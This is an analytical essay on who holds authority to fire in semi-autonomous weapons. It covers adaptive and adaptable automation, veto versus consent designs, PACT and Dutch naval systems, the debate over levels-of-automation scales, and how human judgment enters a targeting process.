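Each person supervised six drones and completed nearly all the tasks, which seems to conflict with the fan-out of about three. Lim and colleagues calculated fan-out differently, dividing the time available for the tasks by the time operators needed. Their drones also needed attention only inside the mission zones. Fan-out figures from different experiments are therefore a poor basis for deciding how many drones to assign to a crew.

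The rule for choosing a drone is safe only because the station requires the operator's command to fire. If the operator skips a drone with two seconds left, it leaves the zone without attacking. On a station where the operator could only veto attacks, the same rule would direct the operator away from a drone that was about to fire.

### What the systems adapted

None of these three adaptive systems took over the decision to release a weapon.

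| Study | Who took part | What the system adapted | Decision to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Operators in a US Air Force study | The simulated task, when signals showed high load | The operator selected the targets |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | 16 adults aged 18 to 28 | Target recognition | The task involved no weapons |
| Lim and colleagues | 30 volunteers, average age 23 | Visual cues and the recommended order of tasks | The operator clicked "Fire" or "Abort" |

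The MIT experiment on vetoes automated arming and firing for some operators, but each operator's level of automation stayed the same throughout, so it did not test what happens when, during an attack, a system switches from needing the operator's consent to giving the operator only a veto.

The adaptive experiments cannot fill this gap, because handing firing to software might leave an overloaded operator with very little spare time. When software takes over target recognition, the operator can use the time saved to watch the map, but when it takes over firing, the operator needs that time to check each attack before the veto window closes, and a mistake could be fatal.

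All three experiments used simulators. The two with young volunteers had sessions of five or ten minutes, so they provide little evidence of how a crew would perform near the end of a long night shift. The most recent experiment is from 2019, so none tested an aid based on the AI models of 2026, which could explain a recommendation or answer an operator's questions about it.

In a direct test, every operator would get the same targets, and commanders would cancel some of them during the mission. One group would have to approve every attack. The other group would also start by approving attacks, but whenever the system detected that an operator was overloaded, it would switch to attacking unless the operator vetoed. Researchers would count each group's attacks on cancelled targets.

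Such a test would have to be large, because wrongful attacks should be rare. Suppose the switch doubled the rate of wrongful attacks from 5 to 10 per cent of the cancelled targets. Researchers would need more than 400 cancelled targets in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, even if the errors were independent. With five cancelled targets per person, as in the MIT experiment, each group would need nearly 90 people, but the MIT experiment had only three people at each level of automation.

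## Who may start a shift of authority to fire

Engagement authority, the permission to apply force to a target, can shift from a person to a machine and back during a mission. Either the operator or the system can start a shift in either direction, which gives four cases.

| Who starts the change | Authority moves to the machine | Authority moves back to the person |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | A Patriot operator switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode | A Phalanx operator switches the gun from automatic to manual mode |
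| The system | Drones that needed approval begin to attack unless someone vetoes | A gun in automatic mode stops and asks for approval because an airliner has come into range |

The upper row is adaptable automation and the lower row is adaptive automation. According to *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, a system that switches by itself is harder to predict, but having to do the switching gives the operator more work.

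Handing authority back to a person during a missile attack could be the most dangerous of the four cases, even though it seems cautious. The gun would stop defending the ship and wait for a decision from someone who was not expecting to make one. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army review by Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2024), recommends clear signals of when and why control is shifting. It also recommends ample warning before automation gives up a task, which is impossible when a missile is seconds from impact.

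### Conditions set in advance

In an intermediate case, a commander sets conditions before the mission, and an event that meets them later triggers the shift of authority without any action by an operator at a console. The doctrine rules on Aegis warships work this way.

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) distinguishes two kinds of logic for such a trigger. Under executive logic, the event starts the preparations and a person approves the final step, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. Under emergency logic, the event starts the action itself without anyone's approval, which is level 7 or higher. If the event is an aircraft coming within 20 kilometres of a ship, the system could prompt the operator to approve a missile launch under executive logic, or launch the missile without approval under emergency logic. A commander who approves a "20-kilometre rule" needs to know which logic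 it uses.

Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, propose "working agreements" in which the user sets a lower and an upper limit on automation beforehand. The system may change the level only within those limits, so that it does not take over responsibility against the user's wishes. If the upper limit for releasing weapons is management by consent, the system cannot go past it, however high the workload. A user who sets the limit at management by exception has agreed in advance to let the system choose when to switch to that level.

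### Plays and authority contracts

Miller and Parasuraman proposed that operators delegate to automation as a supervisor delegates to a team. The operator calls a "play", a named plan such as searching a valley with two drones, and the automation works out the details. One command can change many settings, so the operator can shift authority quickly.

Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a US Air Force prototype that combined spoken plays with manual control by stick and throttle. Nineteen drone operators found the approach promising, though participants in a later trial wanted a more flexible interface. In one intermediate mode, the pilot used the stick to shape a line on the map, nicknamed the "noodle", for the drone to follow. Drawing a path usually took less than a minute, and the researchers estimated that it would save 90 per cent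 of the attention needed to fly the drone by hand.

A play could also include authority to fire. A play called "escort the convoy" might let drones attack anyone who shoots at the vehicles, and an operator who calls it in a hurry may forget that. A designer could reduce this risk by keeping permission to attack out of plays, or by showing it to the operator before the play starts.

British researchers took a more explicit approach for fast jets around 2000, with Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). The pilot makes a contract with the computer for each task, at one of six levels. At level 0 the pilot does everything. The computer gives advice on request at level 1 and unprompted at level 2. It acts at level 3 if the pilot authorises the action, at level 4 unless the pilot revokes it, and at level 5 by itself, though the pilot can interrupt. A pilot could put decoy flares at level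 5 and missile release at level 3.

PACT leaves open who may change the contract. The pilot can set it before the flight, change it in the air, or agree to rules under which the computer changes it when circumstances change. The computer could then move missile release from level 3 to level 4 without a new decision by the pilot, unless the contract fixes it at level 3.

### The Dutch naval designs

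A warship's combat system keeps a record, called a track, of each aircraft or vessel it detects. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski divide the work by track. The officer and the computer form separate views of every track at the same time, and the level of automation determines what the computer may do with its view.

At the "advice" level, the officer can look up the computer's assessment. At the "consent" level, the computer also flags where its assessment differs from the officer's, which is a smaller role than management by consent usually gives it. At the "veto" level, the computer acts on its own assessment and alerts the officer, who can intervene. At the "system" level, it takes over completely. The computer can relieve an officer by taking over only some of the tracks.

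The design has two kinds of trigger. Local aiding deals with a particular track that the officer has missed or put off, such as a hostile missile that nobody has engaged by a certain distance or an aircraft still unidentified at a critical range. Global aiding starts when the officer is overloaded and takes over the work that matters least to the officer's situation awareness, which is unlikely to include a decision to fire.

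De Greef and colleagues tested an adaptive version with four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. Performance was clearly better than with the non-adaptive version, but ratings of workload and trust did not differ. The trial did not include a version in which the officers did the switching.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Dutch defence ministry, applies similar ideas to a fleet of uncrewed boats. Before a mission, users choose which actions need human approval and which the boats may carry out by themselves. They can also lock critical tasks to "human-approved execution" so that nobody can switch them to autonomous mode during the mission.

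The lock is weaker than its name suggests, because the design defines human-approved execution as starting after explicit approval or when a visible countdown expires. A locked task could therefore go ahead while the officer is busy elsewhere, which is management by exception. Two naval experts reviewed the interfaces for the first designs, and two more reviewed the combined one, which is still a concept. Van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that configurable modes may confuse operators about who is in control. They also use "play delegation" for a level at which the automation picks the play and the operator has limited time to veto it, whereas in Miller and Parasuraman's approach the operator calls the play.

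### An aircraft that takes over from its pilot

Some combat aircraft already take control from their pilots. As Inagaki describes it, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The computer does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard, but takes control and flies the manoeuvre if the pilot does not respond. The US Air Force later put such a system into service on its F-16s.

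Pilots have good reasons to accept this takeover. Someone who keeps flying towards a hillside after a warning is almost certainly unconscious, disoriented or distracted. The computer does not have to judge whether anything is hostile. A needless pull-up may spoil an attack run, but the pilot soon regains control. By contrast, an operator who does not fire may have a good reason, and nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong vehicle.

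### The argument for letting the system decide

Inagaki rejects the principle that a person must always have final authority over automation. He draws on William Rouse, who pointed out that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little help. People need the aid most when they are least able to ask for it. De Greef and Arciszewski likewise expect an overloaded operator to neglect the extra task of switching.

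Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed, known as V1, but take off and make an emergency landing if it is above that speed. The pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, understand it, decide and start to brake. The alert may also be false, and a burst tire or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure.

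Inagaki compared expected losses in a probability model and found that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, who should have authority depends on the circumstances. A display that says "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" would help pilots who keep authority. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when the pilot and computer traded authority.

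Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make a similar case for cars. Suppose the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver does nothing. The computer can warn the driver or apply the brakes. If its judgments of the traffic and the driver are independent, the chances of preventing an accident are:

Warning = chance of recognising the danger × chance of recognising that the driver is not braking × chance that the driver responds to the warning

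Automatic braking = chance of recognising the danger × chance of recognising that the driver is not braking

Automatic braking does at least as well as a warning because it does not depend on the driver's response. Suppose, with invented figures, that the driver responds 80 per cent of the time and the other two steps succeed 95 and 98 per cent of the time. A warning then prevents about 74 per cent of accidents, and automatic braking about 93 per cent.

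This reasoning applies to weapons only if four premises hold. The threat must be too fast for a person to handle, and delay must lead to deaths. The system must be able to tell when the operator is overloaded. When a commander has limited the machine's authority in advance, the machine's use of that authority must still count as a human decision.

### Do the premises hold for weapons?

Some threats, such as the missiles the Phalanx defends against, are too fast for people to respond to. But a ship's commander can turn on the Phalanx's automatic mode when entering dangerous waters, well before any missile appears. The need for speed therefore justifies fast automation more than it justifies a system that changes its own authority during an attack. In the take-off example, the aircraft has no safe option because both stopping and continuing can kill, whereas a drone hunting trucks can usually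 wait safely.

Delay can lead to deaths, but so can a mistaken shot. Inagaki and Sheridan note that false alarms are equally likely whether a car's computer warns the driver or brakes. A false warning annoys the driver, but needless braking may cause a rear-end collision.

The difference is much larger for weapons. Suppose a ship's computer monitors 1,000 aircraft, one of which is attacking while the crew does nothing. The computer recognises attackers and inaction as reliably as in the car example, and mistakes 1 per cent of harmless aircraft for attackers. If it only warns, the crew gets about ten false warnings and can dismiss them. If it fires, it attacks about ten harmless aircraft, but the chance of stopping the real attack rises from 74 to 93 per cent. Firing automatically would look far better if almost everything in the sky were an incoming missile.

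The computer's check on the operator does little to prevent these errors. A driver who fails to brake behind a stopping car has almost certainly made a mistake, but an operator who does not fire at an airliner is doing the job correctly. The computer registers "no action" whether the operator has decided to hold fire or has frozen.

Overload is also hard to detect reliably, and even a modest error rate can make many of the alarms false. De Greef and Arciszewski avoid some of the problems with body sensors by estimating the load from the tracks on the screen. In a test with 18 students, perceived workload rose significantly as the number of tracks increased from 9 to 19 to 34 and more of the tracks behaved hostilely. The estimate shows how demanding a situation is, but a skilled officer may cope with 34 tracks and a tired one may struggle with 19.

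Their system therefore also monitors for slow reactions and for growing disagreement between the officer's and the computer's assessments of the tracks. Disagreement is a problematic trigger for weapons because an officer who keeps rejecting "hostile" labels when the computer is wrong would seem overloaded, and the system might then give that computer more authority. Combining the two signs reduces this risk but does not remove it, because an officer who doubts the labels will also take longer to check them.

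Whether authority given in advance counts as a human decision to fire depends on what triggers the change. A commander who lets a ship fire at any missile within five kilometres has decided something about the target, the place and the danger. Letting drones fire without approval whenever the operator's workload score passes 0.70 involves no decision about the target, because an enemy attack, a radio fault or a crowd of refugees on the road could all raise the score that high. It is reasonable to call the first rule a human decision, provided the commander understands how well the ship recognises missiles. The second rule would need separate limits on targets and area to qualify.

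A system-invoked change can also make firing harder. In driving simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted a computer that braked when they had failed to, but were more reluctant to accept one that blocked a lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest "soft protection", which stiffens the steering wheel but still lets the driver turn it with more force. A weapon could similarly require a second confirmation before firing at an aircraft on a civilian route. This delay could be fatal if the aircraft was attacking, but a false alarm would not kill anyone by itself.

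### Four drones and an overloaded operator

In a hypothetical case, an operator supervises four armed drones, each of which needs the operator's approval to attack. The radio is busy, one drone has a fault, and all four propose a target within a few seconds. The system detects that the operator is overloaded, switches the drones to management by exception, and announces the change in a message. Each drone will now fire in 30 seconds unless the operator objects.

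If the operator takes five seconds to read the message and 12 to review each target, the second review ends after 29 seconds. The other two drones then fire at targets that nobody has checked. The system has added a message to read and four deadlines to meet when the operator had the least attention to spare.

The switch also reverses the effect of not answering a proposal already on the screen. If the operator had left one unanswered because the vehicle looked like a bus, the drone will now attack the vehicle unless the operator objects. A designer could apply the new rule only to later proposals, but an overloaded operator would then have to remember which rule covers which drone.

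It is hard to say who decided on the two unchecked attacks. The operator approved neither the attacks nor the switch. An engineer chose the workload threshold, perhaps years earlier, and a commander enabled the feature before anyone had seen the targets. The commander comes closest to having decided on them, but only if someone had explained how often the system switches, how often it is wrong and how many targets could come up at once.

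When the operator must consent to each attack, even a careless approval takes an action for each target, and the attacks stop if the operator stops approving them. A defender of the switch could reply that an overloaded operator would have approved all four attacks without looking, so requiring consent protects nobody, and this will sometimes be true. But the system could also respond to overload by letting the drones circle, holding back new proposals or passing two drones to a colleague. These measures may lose some targets, but even if the drones were protecting a convoy from incoming rockets, a rule triggered by the rockets would be easier to defend than one triggered by the operator's workload.

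Switching back can also cause confusion. An operator who has got used to the countdowns may expect a drone to fire when it is waiting for approval. In this example the mistake means losing a target, but it could mean losing a ship if the weapon were defending one.

### Experiments on who does the switching

No experiment described here compared people with software in starting a shift of authority to fire. The available comparisons involve supporting tasks, and their results are mixed. Inagaki cites a 1991 experiment in which people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves whether to automate a tracking task. A 1993 experiment found a slight disadvantage when the computer started the automation. But in other experiments, leaving the choice to people worked less well when workload changed abruptly, and tired people were less likely to turn the automation on when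 they should have.

Kidwell and colleagues (2012) compared two ways of changing the level of automation for analysing images in a simulation of several drones. In some trials software changed the level according to the participant's performance, and in others participants could change it whenever they liked. Ruff and Calhoun report that people noticed changes elsewhere on the screen slightly better when they controlled the level, perhaps because choosing it kept them alert. They also took slightly longer over the images, which is consistent with the extra work of managing the automation. Both differences were small, so the experiment doesn't show that either method is clearly better.

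Gloria Calhoun, a co-author of that experiment, later favored having the operator change the level of automation in a 2022 review titled *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*. Earlier experiments from her laboratory show some of the difficulties with letting software do it. In the first, adaptive automation improved performance compared with a fixed level, and participants preferred it. But the software raised the level more often than it lowered it, because people tended to perform better at a high level and so rarely met the conditions for reducing it. The researchers then changed the rule so that the level fell more easily, which kept participants more involved and still improved their speed and accuracy on the images. A weapon that used a rule like the original one could shift authority to the machine more easily than back to the operator.

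The benefit may not have come from adapting to the person. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) compared two groups, with 24 participants in total. The level of automation changed with performance in one group and with elapsed time in the other. The groups performed about equally well, with no significant difference. Because the performance-based group also had more changes, the researchers recommended a follow-up study that would match the changes between pairs of participants.

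Using several levels of automation at once can also confuse people. When participants first assigned tasks to drones and then planned the routes, they worked faster if both tasks had similar levels of automation. A harder version of the experiment produced further signs of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about how the automation is set. If two drones wait for approval and two act unless vetoed, an operator could ignore a countdown in the mistaken belief that the drone is waiting for approval.

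Workload is a risky basis for deciding who may start a shift of authority to fire. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a nuclear plant emergency in which an automatic system that allowed a veto finished fastest, but removing the veto gave the lowest workload. A designer who aimed only to reduce a weapon operator's workload could also end up removing the veto.

Recent work outside weapons gives some support for both approaches. *Teaming with Technology*, a review of adaptive automation in industry, reports lower workload and moderate gains in performance. It associates healthier trust with changes that users can see and quickly override, and warns about performance-triggered switches that are opaque or badly timed. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that letting people choose how much an aid explained did not make them use it more accurately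 than a fixed setting did.

Kidwell and colleagues also found a strong link between personality and the level people chose. Highly extraverted participants preferred the highest level, at which they had to respond only to veto a recommendation. Less extraverted participants chose a level at which the software needed their consent. If weapon operators could choose the level in the same way, a target's protection could depend partly on who is on shift, unless the commander set an upper limit for every operator.

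## The argument against a single scale in design

A commander who sets an upper limit on automation has to express it somehow, and so does a navy that orders a new gun. A level on a numbered scale is short and easy to compare with another. Many researchers nevertheless think designers should not rely on one, for these reasons:

1. A mission consists of many functions that run at the same time.
2. People and machines may share each function differently, and may change the arrangement during the mission.
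3. The steps on a scale do not follow a consistent order, so a higher level is not always more of the same thing.

If these premises hold, one number can neither describe a design nor guide the people who have to produce it.

### The Defense Science Board

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, urged the Pentagon to abandon "levels of autonomy" and, in a heading, described defining them as "not useful". The Pentagon had asked the Board how to use autonomy more aggressively, and the Board thought the armed forces were neglecting proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing, so its objection to levels was not a call for less automation.

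The Board had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels. It objected that a computer can handle some functions while others still need a person, so a system can be at several levels at once. Planners had nevertheless treated levels as milestones. They asked which computer functions the next level required, when they should have asked which mix of human and machine work would accomplish the mission. According to the Board, this produced designs that coped badly with unexpected conditions and needed extra staff to fill the gaps. Developers also neglected the screens and tools that show operators whether the machine is doing what they want.

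Most of these plans drew on popular versions of Sheridan's scale, and the Board argued that planners had misread it by assuming that the computer takes over a complete task, that a vehicle operates at one level, and that each level is harder to achieve than the one below. Sheridan and Verplank had limited their 1978 table to a single small decision, which supports the Board on the first two points. The Board was also right about difficulty, because a programmer can move a drone's decision to fire from level 5 to level 6 by replacing the wait for approval with a countdown. Software that lands the drone safely after an engine failure is much harder to write, yet it doesn't change the level of the firing decision.

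The Board had weaker evidence that levels of automation caused the harm it described. It reported that 170 people might support a single drone patrol, but also that planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air and commanders came to want 85 around the clock. That demand would have strained the crews whatever scale the planners had used.

The Board also worried that levels of automation increase fears of uncontrolled machines, and it assured commanders that people supervise every system to some degree. People supervise the Harpy only by setting its limits before launch. A commander who reads that its final dive is at level 7 or higher has good reason to be concerned.

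### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

A year later, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues explained why a single scale of autonomy is confusing even without numbered levels. They were responding to the Board's report, which cited earlier work by their co-author David Woods, so the two publications are not independent.

"Autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency (a machine's ability to take care of itself) or self-directedness (its freedom from outside control). Bradshaw and colleagues plot the two against each other and describe what can go wrong with each combination of high and low.

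| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: the machine has more freedom than it can handle | People may not understand what the machine is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | The machine is a burden on its operator | Under-reliance: people hold back a capable machine |

They give NASA's early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. The rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but a failure would have been so costly that a large team of engineers controlled them closely.

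A single scale of autonomy would lump together upgrades that make a weapon more self-sufficient and upgrades that make it more self-directed, and a manufacturer could advertise either kind as making the weapon "more autonomous". A drone that learns to plan a route around bad weather becomes more self-sufficient. If its software is changed to fire after 20 seconds unless the crew objects, the drone becomes more self-directed but no better at recognising targets, which moves it towards over-trust.

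Bradshaw and colleagues want designers to increase both qualities while keeping them in balance. This advice needs a qualification for weapons. Suppose a drone identifies enemy vehicles as accurately as its crew does. On their diagram, a rule that a person must approve each attack looks like under-reliance. But a government may want that rule because someone has to answer for a death, however accurate the drone is. Bradshaw and colleagues recognise that only people can bear responsibility, but their diagram doesn't account for it.

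They add seven objections to levels. One is that a scale treats different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as equivalent. Another is that it is not always clear which of two actions belongs higher on the scale. A third is that a machine's autonomy depends on its task and surroundings. For example, a thermostat that works well in a house may fail in Antarctica. A fourth is that levels encourage people to imagine simultaneous activities as a sequence.

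The remaining objections are about design. Bradshaw and colleagues expect future systems to need people and machines to support each other while working together, but levels describe only how to divide the work. Levels also do nothing to make a machine usable or understandable, and they give software engineers little guidance on what to build. For example, an engineer building a "level 5" weapon knows that it must wait for approval, but not what the operator needs to see before approving.

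### The 2018 exchange

In March 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue in which specialists debated levels of automation. David Kaber, who had helped develop the levels, wrote the opening paper. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he acknowledged complaints that levels neither identify who is responsible for the outcome nor address the right design question. He still wanted to improve them by making them more detailed and describing, for each level, how people are likely to respond when the automation works and when it does not.

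Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubted that more detail would help. They argued that researchers had been refining the idea of levels of automation for 65 years without producing reliable predictions, and should at least consider rejecting it. They re-examined the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues had combined, found only four whose participants were not students, and added an experiment of their own. The table gives Kendall's tau for routine performance. A positive value means that performance tended to be better with more automation.

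| Experiment | Participants | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues (2009) | Military personnel doing a task outside their expertise | −0.82 |
| The MIT experiment on vetoes | Mostly serving or trainee officers | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | Air traffic controllers | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | Airline pilots | +1 |
| Jamieson and Skraaning's own | Licensed nuclear plant operators | 0 |

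More automation went with better performance in one experiment, worse performance in another and no clear difference in three. A designer could not predict from these results how a warship's crew would respond. But the three experiments that found no clear difference are only weak evidence that the level of automation does not affect performance. The method ranked two levels differently only if their results differed significantly, and a small experiment, such as the MIT one with three people at each level, will often miss a real difference.

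Collecting better data would be expensive. Four functions with only three levels each give 81 possible designs. Testing each design on 20 trained operators would take 1,620 operators, and a navy would have to repeat some of the work when it changed the radar or the screens.

Some replies to Kaber combined support with criticism. Kaber (2019) summarised most of the replies in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*. Christopher Miller, co-inventor of the "plays" that operators call, accepted that discrete levels can reveal some links between automation and human performance, but objected that they leave out details a designer needs, especially how a person and a machine negotiate who does what. Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does a task, but not who else could do it if circumstances changed.

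Christopher Wickens defended the approach most directly. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argued that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others. He conceded that people's responses do not always change smoothly from one level to the next. Mica Endsley thought levels were useful but too narrow, and made them one variable in a larger model. Her *Situation awareness and the future of automation* lists the level of autonomy alongside other choices, such as which functions to automate and when. The model also covers the interface, which can help or hinder an operator at any level.

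Even Sheridan, who had his own scale, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science. He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". That view is hard to reconcile with using his levels as a formula, but designers can still use them to discuss a design.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is true of weapons, as the Predator's different levels for steering and firing show. Airlines had the same problem. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that wrote rigid levels into their policies. The airlines found that the many ways pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions did not fit on a single scale, so they revised their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

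The second premise is also true, since a Patriot crew can change modes during a battle. Separate levels can describe such changes, but the list soon grows long. A drone with four main tasks, four functions per task and three mission phases would need 48 levels. Averaging them into a single level would not be useful to an engineer, though the 48 separate levels might be.

The third premise is only partly true. The 1978 scale does put permission to fire in a consistent order, and there is a real break between levels 5 and 6. If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval (level 5) does not fire, but one that the operator can only veto (level 6) does. The Board's description of autonomy as a continuum leaves out this break.

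The order of the levels doesn't reliably rank how much control an operator has over the outcome. At level 6, an operator might have two seconds to veto a missile launch. At level 7, an operator might learn of the launch only afterwards but have a minute to divert the missile before it lands. The operator at level 7 would have the better chance of preventing a mistake. The levels also don't rank how skilled a machine is, as the Harpy shows.

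The first two premises alone establish the conclusion for a whole weapon. A number can accurately describe who needs whose permission for one decision in one mode, but it gives the designer little guidance because it leaves out the time available, the evidence on the screen and how many other targets are waiting.

### Which criticisms apply to every model

Critics sometimes reject levels of automation altogether because of faults that only a single scale has. The model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 avoids some of those faults by giving each function its own level.

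| Criticism | One level for the whole machine | A separate level for each function |
|---|---|---|
| Several functions run at once | Applies | Does not apply |
| People and machines change how they share the work | Applies | Applies unless designers give levels for each phase |
| One number can mix skill with permission | Applies | Applies only if a level mixes them |
| People and machines often do a task together | Applies | Applies |
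| Automating one task changes people's other tasks | Applies | Applies |
| Predictions for expert crews have little support | Applies | Applies |
| Levels do not identify who is responsible | Applies | Applies |

The lack of support for predictions about experts is especially a problem for the model with separate levels, because Onnasch and colleagues considered both functions and levels when they ranked the degree of automation. More detailed levels alone do not solve this problem.

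Automating one task also changes the work that remains. Bradshaw and colleagues warn against treating a machine as a simple substitute for a person. An operator who no longer searches the video for vehicles still has to judge when the software might have missed one, which takes different skills. A designer who lowers one level and raises another may therefore create a task that neither level covers.

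Knowing the level of automation is also not enough to determine who is responsible for an attack. If an overloaded operator's drones attacked at level 6, an investigator would still have to find out who allowed the system to switch them to that level.

The dispute is partly about words. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes a separate 2018 paper in which Kaber distinguished automation from autonomy. Kaber called an agent "autonomous" only if it can sustain itself in its environment, needs no help and sets its own goals, and he argued that autonomy in this sense has no levels. The Phalanx is not autonomous by that standard because it cannot choose its goals, but the decision to fire can still have a level of automation. The Board's complaint that scales imply levels of machine intelligence therefore applies more to Clough's chart for drones than to a scale of permission.

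### Four uses of a level

Levels of automation work best as vocabulary. Smart Information Flow Technologies, a research company, described Sheridan's scale as a measure of authority, which shows how a person and a machine relate to each other but little about what each is doing. Within that limit, "level 6 for weapon release, in automatic mode" is a useful phrase if the speaker and listener have the same version of the scale in mind.

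A level is useful as an experimental variable if the researchers also describe exactly what changed. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots flew with manual control, partial automation or full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot released the weapon. Tracking errors were higher under manual control than under either form of automation, and pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The results support leaving weapon release to the pilot for performance reasons as well as ethical ones. Readers can interpret these results because they know which steps the computer took over. In the MIT experiment, by contrast, the lower levels changed the display and level 6 changed who fired, so any effect of "the level" could have come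 from either change.

Levels are much less useful as a design method. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, the software architect Clinton Chapman asked whether anyone found them helpful. Jamieson, who was there, reports that nobody answered yes. Their silence is weak evidence, but these were engineers with good reason to want a method that worked. Kaber suggests using levels early in design to sketch feasible ways of dividing the work, then turning to other methods to study the tasks, the prototype and how people adapt to the finished system.

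The worst use of a level of automation is as a target in a contract or development plan. Mary Cummings, a co-author of the MIT experiment, described this danger at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018). She said her engineering students take levels literally and, when they hear there is a level five, think, "I'm going to design to level five". She pointed out that a single mission may need several levels, and that the level needed can depend on the phase of flight.

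A contractor has a financial reason to read a level just as literally. Suppose an air force orders a drone that can attack at "level 6". One company offers live video and 30 seconds to veto, and another offers a line of text and five seconds. If the contract does not define how much time is enough for a veto, both can claim to meet it, and the second may well be cheaper. A plan to "reach level 6 by 2030" is even worse, because a company could meet it by removing the approval step from a drone that already suggests targets.

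### Do defence bodies still use levels?

The Pentagon does not use a numbered scale in its current rules for autonomous weapons, although it did not have to follow the Board, whose reports do not necessarily represent official policy. Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons into categories and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without numbering those levels. The UN experts' draft of December 2025 has no numbered levels either.

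Defence researchers still use levels of automation. In 2026, van Tuijn and colleagues used them as a shared language for designing the Dutch control system for uncrewed boats. Users set the level for each action, so the designers do not need one level for the whole fleet. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law has numbered the stages of its plan for attack drones, much as the American planners did before 2012.

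The American directive determines which weapons need senior approval. It does not show whether the offices that buy drones have stopped using levels of automation in their development plans, where the Board thought these levels did the most damage.

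## Where human judgment enters an attack

A level of automation describes who starts an attack, but much of the judgment behind it comes from people who never see the target. Some set limits for the weapon a few hours beforehand, and others tested its software years earlier. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that any analysis of human control should centre on how armed forces choose and attack targets in practice.

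### One attack from testing to impact

An imaginary army wants to stop enemy tanks from crossing a river at night. It has a loitering munition that recognises tanks by radar and engine noise.

Engineers test the munition and find that it reliably distinguishes tanks from cars but often mistakes bulldozers for tanks. Countries that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The army's reviewers can advise against using the munition near building sites, but they cannot judge a particular attack because nobody has planned one yet.

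Commanders then issue rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. In a NATO operation, the alliance's political leaders also approve broad sets of targets, such as ground forces. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) describes how military staff narrow these down, check the intelligence and the law, and choose a means of attack. They may select one vehicle at a known location or every vehicle of a certain type. In this example, they select all tanks near the crossing because scouts have not located individual ones.

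Planners compensate for the munition's weakness by picking a stretch of riverbank without farms or building sites. They also let the munition search only from 1:00 to 2:00 a.m., when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy vehicles.

At 1.00, an officer compares the latest reconnaissance pictures with the plan and launches the munition. According to Roorda, such an officer needs to know the current situation, how the weapon behaves, what might change before impact, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and orders require. An officer who still has doubts should postpone or cancel the attack.

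At 1.40, the software detects a heavy vehicle and classifies it as a tank, and the munition dives. A person can look at the vehicle and call off the attack until shortly before impact, but only if the munition has a video link.

In his chapter of the collection edited by Williams and Scharre, Roorda identifies a point of "no return", after which people can no longer influence the violent effects. This point comes after launch for a cruise missile that accepts new instructions in flight, but at launch for a weapon that finds its own targets without a link. Without the video link, the army's last chance to change its decision would therefore come about 40 minutes earlier.

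### The three weapons on the timeline

| Step | Predator | Phalanx, automatic mode | Original Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | The crew or its commanders pick a particular object | The crew sets the speeds that count as a threat | Planners set the radar signals that count as a target |
| Limiting area and time | Commanders can change the limits during the flight | The commander decides where and for how long to leave the mode on | Planners set the search area before launch |
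| Activation | Take-off commits nobody to an attack | The commander switches on the mode | The launch is the last human decision |
| Identification | The crew watches live video | The computer classifies the object while an operator watches a display | The weapon matches radar signals unobserved |
| Release | The crew gives the command | The computer opens fire | The weapon dives |
| Calling it off | The crew can hold fire | The operator can stop the gun | Nobody can intervene |

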